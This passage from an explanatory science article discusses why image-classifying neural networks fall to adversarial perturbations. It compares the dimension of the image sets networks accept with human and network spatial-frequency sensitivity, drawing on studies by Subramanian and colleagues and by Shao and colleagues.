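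The link between dimension and robustness is also a correlation. Nobody had trained these networks to reduce the dimension, and adversarial training could lower it as a side effect of moving the boundary away from pictures. Salvatore and colleagues offer the ellipsoid as a reason to think that dimension is a cause, but they conclude only that reducing the dimension is probably necessary for robustness, not that it would be enough.

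They also argue that their account explains things that other theories don't. Robust networks shrink the entire set of pictures they accept, but they would only need to ignore faint predictive features if those features were the whole problem. Training can also change the dimension of the set, whereas the number of pixels, which other theories blame, is fixed for a given kind of picture.

### The frequencies that people use

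People and networks also differ in the scale of detail they rely on. Vision researchers measure this scale by spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across a picture. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry fine texture.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to pictures one frequency range at a time and measured how much people and networks could tolerate. The 14 people were sensitive to noise in a band only one octave wide (a doubling of frequency), from around 28 to 56 cycles per picture, where one cycle covers four to eight pixels. The 76 networks were sensitive to bands 2.3 to 6 octaves wide.

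A perturbation outside the human band could therefore disturb a network while barely affecting people. This suggests that minimal adversarial examples look meaningless because they use detail that is too fine or too coarse to help people recognise objects. But adversarial training made the networks' bands even wider, and an adversarially trained network had the widest band of all, so networks evidently don't become robust by narrowing their band to match people's.

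Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the frequency explanation directly in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with networks that earlier researchers had made more robust by training them to match recordings of human brain activity. Across seven of these networks and four controls, the more of an attack's perturbation fell within the human band, the more robust the network was, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

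Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on that band by scrambling all other frequencies in some of the training pictures. The networks relied on it more but became less robust. Training networks to rely on the lowest frequencies improved robustness a little, but much less than matching brain activity had. The researchers conclude that the change in frequencies is probably a by-product of learning to represent objects more as people do.

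The correlation with dimension needs the same kind of test. Researchers could train networks, without using adversarial examples, to assign a smaller range of pictures to each class, and then measure whether the smallest perturbations that fool them become larger and more meaningful.
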